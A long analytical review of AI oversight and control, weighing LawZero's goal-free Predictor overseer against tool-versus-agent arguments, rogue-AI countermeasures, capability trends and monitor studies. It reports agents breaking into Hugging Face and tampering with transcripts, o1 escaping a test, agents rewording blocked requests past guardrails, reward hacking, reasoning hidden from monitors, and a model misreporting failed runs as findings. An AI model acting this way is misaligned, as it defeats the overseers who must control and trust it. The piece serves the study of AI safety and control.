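At a million actions a day, agents take 10,000 in less than fifteen minutes. To keep the total risk for those 10,000 actions at 1%, the code would have to block every action with a risk above about one in a million.

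If the risks all came from a single possible mistake instead, the chance of any harm would be only one in 10,000, but if that mistake happened, all 10,000 actions would go wrong together.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a shared risk budget to limit the total risk, and someone would have to decide when it resets. An agent can get around a budget that resets with every task by dividing a theft into many small tasks, but if the budget never resets, the overseer will eventually block everything. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such schemes to future work.

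### Is a predictor with a rule already an agent?

A predictor joined to a blocking rule favours one outcome, the absence of harm, and acts to bring it about. By LawZero's account, this combination has each of the three ingredients of agency to some degree. A critic could therefore say that LawZero has only moved part of the agent into the scaffold instead of getting rid of it.

Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the guarded Predictor as intentionally sensitive to consequences, but argue that the goal is explicit and people can audit it.

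Agency comes in degrees, and an overseer that can only allow or block each request needs very little of it. It doesn't search for ways to reduce harm, as an agent with that goal would. An agent that plans twenty steps ahead, with fifty possible commands at each step, has about 10³⁴ plans to choose from. Some would reduce the recorded harm in ways nobody wanted, such as deleting the incident log or disabling every computer in the company. The overseer can't carry out any of these plans because it can only answer requests. It can still do damage by blocking or allowing the wrong things, but people can list those failures in advance.

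The claim that people can audit the system is only partly true. A line of code that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 1% is easy to read, but its effect depends on estimates from a neural network that nobody can read that way. An auditor can confirm from the code that the scaffold has no other goal, but has to rely on LawZero's training method to make the Predictor's estimates honest.

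An agent could also run its own search, rewording a blocked request until it finds a version that the rule wrongly allows. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting through, the agent has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. A limit on repeated denials, like the one OpenAI puts on Codex, is a sensible defence.

LawZero's defence gets weaker as the scaffold does more. If the scaffold carries out whatever plans the Predictor predicts will work, people can read every line of the scaffold's code, but the plans still come from the model. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions.

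### Interrupting a running system

An overseer that can interrupt a running system has to keep watching it instead of waiting for requests. Code can call a predictor every second, so watching doesn't require goals. Stopping the system is harder because an abrupt stop can do harm.

LawZero's rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is risky, and that a guardrail on actions needs some conservative default to fall back on. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving patient records from one hospital database to another when the overseer detects signs that somebody has hijacked it. The Predictor might give these estimates:

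| Option | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | 6% |
| Stop it at once | 4% |
| Let it finish the current batch, then stop it | 1% |

An immediate stop would be better than doing nothing, but worse than a short wait. The code can choose the option with the lowest figure if people have listed the options beforehand. If the overseer has to invent a safe way to stop an unfamiliar system, it has to plan, and a predictor with a simple rule is not enough.

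Human approval works better after an interruption than before it. When a mistaken stop causes only a delay, code can stop the agent immediately, and a person can take an hour to decide whether to restart it. This doesn't work for an agent controlling a power grid or an aircraft, where an hour's pause could be disastrous.

### Investigating an unknown system

An investigator has to choose where to look, because it doesn't start with a proposed action to judge. A predictor can estimate how much each step would reveal, though it doesn't choose which one to take. For scientific research, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 favouring experiments that should greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. People would then carry out or simulate the experiments.

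The same method could help trace a cyberattack. Suppose investigators think that a foreign state and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible. A log from one server would point to the right culprit 90% of the time, and a log from another would do so 60% of the time. Settling the question would require one bit of information. The better log would provide about 0.53 bits and the other about 0.03, so investigators should ask for the better one first.

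If code carried out the most informative step automatically, the whole system would have the goal of learning as much as possible. That goal can be dangerous. For example, the system could learn a lot by cutting off a city's power to see whether the attack stopped. Bengio and colleagues would use the guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and would exclude any that tamper with the sources of information. These precautions may be enough when an AI searches records that investigators already hold, but they are less convincing when it enters unfamiliar systems, where nobody can list the possible steps in advance.

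Exercises at the RAND Corporation suggest how much could depend on the result of such an investigation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour scenario played by four groups, 50 people in all, acting as the US president's senior national security advisers. About a third were current or former officials. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government was struggling to identify the attacker. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

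The response that participants wanted depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| Rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so an overseer that gave each explanation a 50% chance would not have told the participants which to do. They therefore looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. An overseer that reported its uncertainty honestly would at least have shown them that they needed such steps.

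Better information would have solved only some of the participants' problems. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could shut down only those, and some suggested building physical switches into them. An AI could help identify the machines most at risk, but it couldn't supply the switches or make the companies that build and run the machines cooperate. The government would also need those companies to report what was happening on their networks.

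The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would want to know in such a crisis, but not much evidence of whether an AI could find it out, because the organisers revealed the culprit halfway through.

### Pursuing a rogue AI across networks

Vermeer (2025), one of the organisers, also studied what a government could do once a rogue AI had escaped. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials have judged it a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. It considers only options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide, which excludes more local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

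Two of his options don't use AI, and both look very bad. The United States could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, but he estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 weapons. Other nuclear powers might also mistake this for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its remaining copies without the internet to coordinate.

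Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI, in one of two forms. One form, digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power to deny it to the rogue AI. The vermin would need to break into machines and modify themselves to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it. Without one, people could defeat the rogue AI and still be left with a self-copying program that had adapted to resist removal.

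Hunter/killer AI would spread in a similar way, but would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would also need to break into machines, outmatch an adaptable opponent, and remain under human control or share human aims. Vermeer suspects that an AI under human control may be unable to outmatch the rogue, because it might need the same independence to compete.

He calls both forms tool AI, meaning narrow models whose designers have removed or restricted their agency. The label doesn't suit them, because a program favours an outcome and chooses ways to bring it about if it breaks into computers, adapts to resistance and keeps going until its opponent is gone. Digital vermin might have too little intelligence to be agents in the strict sense, but a hunter/killer AI able to defeat a capable opponent would be an agent.

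Asking a person to approve each step would probably be too slow. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies, their number doubles every hour, and the hunters then delete a fixed share of them. If the hunters delete 60%, the number falls by a fifth each hour, and the last copy is gone after about 31 hours. If waiting for approval reduces the share to 40%, the number rises by a fifth each hour and passes 280,000 in the same time. People could instead approve the whole campaign, with limits on which machines the hunters may enter and for how long. The hunters would still have a great deal of autonomy, because they would choose the individual steps.

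A guardrail could check each of the hunters' steps faster than a person could, but Vermeer thinks guardrails might also hold the hunters back too much. He thinks more computing power could make up for this, since a government could give the hunters entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power from many separate devices. This helps only if extra computing power makes the hunters more capable, which Vermeer assumes it does.

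Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative and warns that people might lose control of them or that the rogue AI might exploit their weaknesses. His assumption that AI could break into well-defended computers looks more plausible now, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after his study appeared. But the incident also makes AI look harder to control, because the agents were not supposed to leave their test. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

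LawZero's researchers also doubt that a system without agency could do this job. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, and that it is an open question whether anyone can build a safe one. They would use the Scientist AI to help answer that question, because an agent that people couldn't trust might hide a back door in the design.

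## Whether capability can be separated from autonomy

LawZero's researchers concede that defeating a rogue AI might take an agent. For monitoring and vetoing, they expect a system to be highly capable without having goals or choosing its own course of action. Their plan depends on three claims that people often run together:

- Capability can be separated from autonomy in principle.
- Separating them costs little.
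- Companies and governments that compete with one another would accept the cost.

A predictor that judged every command perfectly but took an hour over each would support only the claim about principle.

The older debate about tools and agents also conflates autonomy with goal-directedness. Codex's reviewer has some autonomy because it approves requests without asking anyone, but that alone doesn't give it a stake in what happens. So even if an AI must act without human involvement, it doesn't follow that it must have goals.

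### The cost of waiting for people

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the best-known case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Half of that case is economic. Under Amdahl's law, the steps nobody speeds up limit the speed of the whole process. If a person causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed.

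OpenAI's illustrative tally for Codex, with 720 reviews in 10,000 actions, shows how the limit works. Suppose the agent takes five seconds per action and waits for every review, which takes a person three minutes or an AI reviewer ten seconds.

| Who reviews | Total time, present agent | Total time, agent ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 50 hours | 37 hours |
| An AI reviewer | 16 hours | 3.4 hours |
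| Nobody | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |

When a person has to review an agent's work, making the agent ten times as fast saves only a quarter of the total time, because the review still takes as long. The agent's owner therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the agent improves.

Gwern adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves but later mainly picked among the computers' suggestions. By about 2007, they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

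This is a strong argument against having a person approve every step, but a weak one against an overseer without goals, which can review requests automatically. In the example, the AI reviewer adds only two hours to the present agent's work. But with the faster agent, reviews take up about 60% of the total time, so operators would want a quicker reviewer or fewer reviews. LawZero's slower mode, which uses the Explainer, would be an obvious thing to cut.

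### Choosing what to learn

Gwern's technical argument is that agents will also be better at thinking. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it equivalent to a tool, so the best possible agent must do at least as well as the best possible tool. This holds if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, but it doesn't establish how much better the agent would be.

An AI that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose an AI has to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a drug becomes toxic. If somebody tests doses at random, the AI will need roughly a thousand results to locate the limit to within a milligram or so. If the AI chooses the doses, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with each test, so it needs only ten. Gwern cites the general result for toy problems of this kind, which is that choosing the examples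 reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

The essay gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It played at a professional level after learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in those games.

These examples involve very different kinds of choice, and LawZero's training rule excludes only some of them.

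| What the system chooses | Gwern's example | Could LawZero's Predictor do it? |
|---|---|---|
| What to concentrate on, and how long to calculate | Attention mechanisms | Yes |
| Which examples in a fixed collection to train on | Concentrating on hard cases | Yes, if the only aim is a better fit to the data |
| Which new data to request | Querying a search engine for useful images | Only indirectly, if people or code collect the data for a later training run |
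| What to do, with rewards for the results | Go programs playing themselves, robots practising a grip | No |

The choices in the top two rows make a network more capable without rewarding it for its effects on the world, so they pose no problem for LawZero. In the other rows, separating capability from autonomy might have serious drawbacks. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Scientist AI has no drive to find an experiment that would decide between two equally good theories. People could run the experiment and add the result to the next training run, but they would learn more slowly than an AI that ran its own experiments.

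LawZero hopes to make up some of the difference with artificial practice examples, which it has compared to practice games of Go. Gwern gives a reason to doubt the comparison. A program trained on randomly generated Go boards would learn much less than one trained on positions from human games, because almost none of the random positions would occur in games between good players. AlphaGo's practice was useful because the program kept playing its best moves and then improving on them. A world model with nothing to direct it towards important examples might generate a great deal of useless practice.

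### Planning around obstacles

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps hid most of the difficulty. Even a route finder can't check every route, so it searches using rules of thumb, and its answer depends partly on which routes they find. On harder problems, the program has to invent its own methods. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that produced better plans than people do across many fields would have to be able to do this kind of research.

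Showing people the result is difficult too. Yudkowsky repeats an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient is certain to die soon. It correctly predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. A system that selects explanations by their effects can do this even if it controls only a screen.

Yudkowsky thought that building a safe tool might even turn out to be the best strategy, but that it would need nearly the same specialists and insights as building a safe agent. He was objecting to the claim that capability is easy to separate from autonomy, and didn't claim that a safe tool was impossible.

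The objection is also about tools that make plans. An overseer that reviews a proposed command doesn't need to search all possible commands, because the agent has already chosen one. The patient example depends on training that selects answers by their effects, which LawZero forbids. The objection is more serious for an overseer that has to investigate an unfamiliar attack, because it must generate the possibilities itself.

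Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that the ability to succeed at long tasks and the tendency to behave as if one wanted something are nearly the same thing. He uses "wanting" to mean only that a system keeps bringing about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which can turn out in three ways. A plan covering every case would need about 3.5 billion branches. Nobody can write that plan in advance, so something has to check the result of each step and work out how to get back on course.

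The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description well, since they kept inventing new methods for days. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

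The usual reply is that the persistence may belong to the whole system rather than to the model inside it. After every step, a scaffold could use a predictor to estimate which of several next moves would most probably finish the project, then carry out that move. This system would pursue its goal around obstacles, as Soares expects, but an engineer could change the goal by editing one line. A chess engine also plans far ahead, but it does nothing to prevent interference from outside the game, such as an opponent tipping over the board.

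Soares's argument therefore shows that something must keep redirecting the work on a long project, but not that the predictor must supply the goal. The reply is less reassuring for the most capable agents, because companies now train them by rewarding them for finishing long projects, which can build persistence into the model itself.

### Dividing the work among bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a different way to get general capability in *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019). He pictured a large collection of AI services, each of which does a particular job with limited time and resources and then stops. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything. No single system would need a long-term goal of its own. Gwern, who disagrees, summarises Drexler's economic claim as the view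 that narrow tools will win out despite the advantages of agency.

An overseer could be divided into separate services. One might describe what a command does, another might look for similar incidents, and another might estimate the harm. But some attacks can be detected only by examining all of an agent's commands together. If an agent steals data through forty harmless-looking commands and each service examines one of them, none will detect the theft. One service therefore needs the whole record and the freedom to decide what to request from the others, which means it needs more autonomy than they do.

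Companies have since built general models that can write, program and reason about law or medicine, which counts against Drexler's expectation that separate narrow systems would be more economical. His idea of dividing labour holds up better when applied to jobs than to models. OpenAI, for example, keeps Codex's reviewer separate from the agent it reviews, and gives the reviewer one bounded decision at a time.

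Drexler didn't think bounded services would make agents harmless. In a passage that appears in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he takes it for granted that worries about agents are important. The post itself points out that anyone with the methods for building safe tools could probably also use them to build dangerous agents.

Suppose people ask a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the AI itself is one of those resources, and often the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. The tool could recommend this without wanting autonomy, just by reporting accurately that the work would go better if people stopped checking each step. By Amdahl's law, that will often be true.

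### Using a prover that nobody trusts

LawZero assigns creativity and approval to separate components. A generator, which the later safety case calls the Explainer, can propose any hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator then judges them. Fornasiere and colleagues think only the estimator needs to meet the highest safety standard, because a misleading argument does no harm if the estimator detects that it is misleading. They compare this to a court judging charges brought by the police.

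The precedent comes from computer science, where a weak but honest verifier can often learn from a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman wants to know whether two socks have different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and it would guess correctly twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, she can therefore be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself and doesn't trust the prover.

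Proof-checking software does something similar for mathematics. It accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed rules, so it doesn't matter what kind of system wrote the proof or why. That system can search freely, use reinforcement learning and have any amount of autonomy within its computer. This is good evidence that people can use a highly capable system without trusting it.

The precedent covers only part of an overseer's work. In the sock test and in mathematics, the verifier has a procedure with a known chance of error. Nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding whether a software update will harm people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which can raise the probability a network assigns to a conjecture. But a sketch can be persuasive and wrong, so mathematicians also want the full proof.

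Suppose one in ten of a generator's plans is safe, and the estimator approves 90% of the safe plans and 1% of the unsafe ones. About 91% of the approved plans will be safe. Now suppose training makes the generator so good at writing convincing plans that the estimator approves half of the unsafe ones. Only about 17% of the approved plans will then be safe. The estimator has become inadequate without acquiring any goals, because the generator it checks has improved.

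Fornasiere and colleagues also mention actor-critic systems, in which one network proposes actions and another scores them. Developers have long used these systems to build more capable AI, so dividing the work this way need not reduce capability. But the critic usually learns to predict reward, so these systems are more a precedent for dividing the work than for keeping the critic neutral.

The design makes separation possible in principle for any problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. How much capability is lost depends on how many of an overseer's problems are of this kind. For example, a claim that a program leaks a password is easy to check if the generator also supplies an input that causes the leak, but no single input can show that the program is safe.

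### What recent models show

METR measures how much work AI agents can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons on METR's tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

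The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal increases in human time also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

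These results show that AIs can work alone for long periods, but not that autonomy made them capable. METR tests how far each model gets by itself. To test whether autonomy is a source of capability, researchers would also have to give the same model the same task with a person approving each step, or with permission only to advise. Larger models, better scaffolds and more reinforcement learning have also arrived together, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

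Figures from real work are lower than those extrapolated from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that METR-style horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores were, at an 80% success rate, 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

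OpenAI's success rates also vary greatly by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents had a 79% success rate at checking training runs but a 75% failure rate at writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. This is mildly encouraging for AI oversight, because an overseer's work is closer to watching a training run than to writing complex software. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the two kinds of task may differ in difficulty as well as in how much planning they need.

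Autonomy is still limited in this work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The researchers were apparently still contributing, unlike the chess players who had become a handicap. Little of the agents' work was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments, but they had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

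Few studies come close to comparing the same models with and without some form of autonomy. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured what models can do without a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of the tasks that models can complete this way has doubled only about once a year, while at METR's current rate the length they can complete without that restriction grows about tenfold in the same time. Letting a model choose what to think about next therefore seems to matter a great deal, as Gwern would predict. The comparison is rough because the tasks may differ. It also concerns choices about what to compute, and LawZero's design allows long reasoning too, so the result doesn't show that an overseer needs freedom to act in the world.

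The effects of tools and reinforcement learning are harder to separate. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of setup, so the lack of tools may not be the reason. It also had only about a year of earlier data for this benchmark, which makes acceleration hard to detect.

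Reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer, and judgements about harm often can't be checked that way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If reward-based training adds little to such judgements, an overseer may lose less by going without it than a programming agent would. This gives some reason for hope, but nobody has shown that a predictor trained LawZero's way would judge any better.

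### What Moonshot could and couldn't remove

A company might instead start with a capable general model and take out whatever makes it dangerous. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried this with hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It removed cyberattack material from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored.

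Removing the material that taught hacking most directly doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the two models have the same base and differ mainly in their later training, with the newer model getting much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the improvement probably survived because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and trying again when something fails.

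The rise from 33% is some evidence that reinforcement learning produces capability quickly, because the base model stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot also rebuilt its training system and may have changed the data in other ways.

Removing the material seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities, since Moonshot says that it rivals the best American models at coding. But the separation was very incomplete. A more thorough removal would probably have had to cut into the programming skills that customers pay for. Moonshot may also have stopped well short of what its method could do.

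The same applies to planning. An overseer has to understand plans to recognise a dangerous one, so developers can't remove the knowledge that an agent would use. LawZero doesn't propose to remove it. Kimi's result shows how hard it is to remove an ability from a general model, but LawZero is trying to prevent a preference from forming in a new one. The result does count against the cheaper plan of training an ordinary agent and then filtering out its agency.

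### Whether competitors would accept the cost

Even a modest disadvantage could matter between rivals. Customers mostly want results rather than advice. In Gwern's example, people want to arrive without driving more than they want good directions from Google Maps. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that laboratories are making their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense. Anthropic and OpenAI have already moved toward more autonomy by largely replacing permission prompts with AI reviewers.

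If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a laboratory that falls six months behind will offer agents with horizons about a third as long as its rivals'. LawZero's guardrail would have to keep pace with the more capable agents, although their developers can use every method LawZero has ruled out.

An overseer would be easier to sell than Karnofsky's tools, because a company that buys a guardrail can keep its agents and most of their speed. The drawbacks are the reviews and the actions blocked by mistake, which insurers, hospitals and banks may consider acceptable. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though the competitive pressure to use them would remain. That pressure would also affect the overseer's design. A company could train its reviewer on user satisfaction to make it faster or more popular with customers, which would bring back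 the kind of reward that LawZero wants to exclude.

Companies do sometimes make sacrifices for safety. Moonshot gave up part of its model's hacking ability, although few paying customers would have missed it. OpenAI has also expressed doubts about developing AI quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) adds that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily make rapid self-improvement by AI desirable. According to the same report, the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

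A mandatory rule would influence companies' decisions more than good intentions would. If every company had to put an independent guardrail on its agents, none would lose customers to a domestic rival by doing so. Foreign rivals might still ignore the rule, as Goertzel expected them to ignore a ban on research. But adding a guardrail requires a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI development, so a government would risk less by being the only one to require it.

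## How AI overseers perform, and what their own goals do to them

A law requiring every company to put a guardrail on its agents would help only if the guardrails worked. LawZero's 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. If that is right, anyone who falls behind in building AI also loses the ability to supervise it. But people often supervise work they couldn't do themselves. A newspaper editor, for example, can find a gap in an investigation she couldn't have carried out.

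### How strong an overseer has to be

An overseer often has an easier job than the agent it monitors, because the agent has to get every step right and the overseer only has to notice one that looks wrong. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to steal money from a bank, and an overseer has a 20% chance of recognising each step as suspicious. If those chances are independent, the overseer will detect the theft about 89% of the time. Overseers may also have advantages unrelated to intelligence, such as more time to think or access to records that the agent can't see.

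If the theft takes only one step, the overseer has only one 20% chance to catch it. Ten steps don't help much if they all rely on something the overseer doesn't understand, because whatever hides the first step will probably hide the rest.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AIs that may be more capable than their supervisors. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). The assisted participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. This was encouraging, but the chatbot was not trying to mislead them, as an AI under oversight might.

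An AI can also judge badly when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the daily work of their employer, Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, where a careful colleague would have suspected the limit. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at those requiring judgement, which is a problem for oversight because so much of it requires judgement.

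### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much an overseer suffers from being weaker than the AI it watches. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to detect or stop a Houdini. Each model played both roles against a range of opponents, and got a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

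P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap in scores means people would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

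| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly against them | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
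| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | Helps the monitor, hardly helps the AI | 9.4% |

Although Debate looks by far the best, a judge this far behind does little better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a player making random choices would almost never win.

Debate and Backdoor Code are the most relevant to an overseer without goals, because in both the Guard only reads something and gives a verdict. In Wargames, the Guard submits a list of five actions every round, which makes it an agent.

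The estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to supervise an even stronger one. Whether this helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally able. Suppose ratings in some game rise point for point with general ability, and the AI to be supervised is 400 points more able than the first Guard.

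| Advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard ahead by 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| Neither side ahead | 9% | 6% | 3% |

In the top row, two steps work better than one because each Guard faces an opponent only 200 points more able than itself and wins 76% of the time, so both Guards win about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). In the bottom row, each extra step only adds another chance to lose. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the Guard from the start and in which extra ability helps the Guard more than its opponent.

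They also point out that developers would have to succeed with every new generation of AI. If each generation brought an independent 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations.

The experiment is better evidence that the type of task matters a great deal than it is for any particular success rate, and its figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The models included GPT-4o and others of its time, and they were playing parts assigned by a prompt. The 10% for Backdoor Code comes from lines fitted to the ratings. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers didn't do much better than 50% against the weakest inspectors. More capable attackers won more often only because more of their malicious programs worked. The hidden behaviour in working programs was no harder for the inspector to find.

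### Monitors in daily use

According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. This keeps the gap in ability between monitor and agent small. The paper calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and check several claims about these monitors, including that they cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue agent, and are themselves trustworthy.

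Monitoring failed in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI wasn't running its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, on the agents involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly and at length. The agents also tried to tamper with their transcripts. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

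Written reasoning may become less useful to monitors even if no agent tampers with it. Anthropic's researchers worry that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

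Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and another copy learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know beforehand what the activity represents. However, a description can be partly false and still allow a good reconstruction, and the tool's descriptions do sometimes contain made-up details. The method also takes a lot of computation. At 300 tokens (short pieces of text) per description, describing every position in a transcript of 100,000 tokens would require generating 30 million tokens.

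An approach that takes less computation is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise one kind of activity inside a model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat for reward, and probes that detect it quickly enough to use while the model is running. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has a financial interest in the result. Of the monitors here, a probe comes closest to an overseer without goals, because it only produces a score. But a probe trained to recognise cheating may not recognise sabotage, so somebody has to know what to look for.

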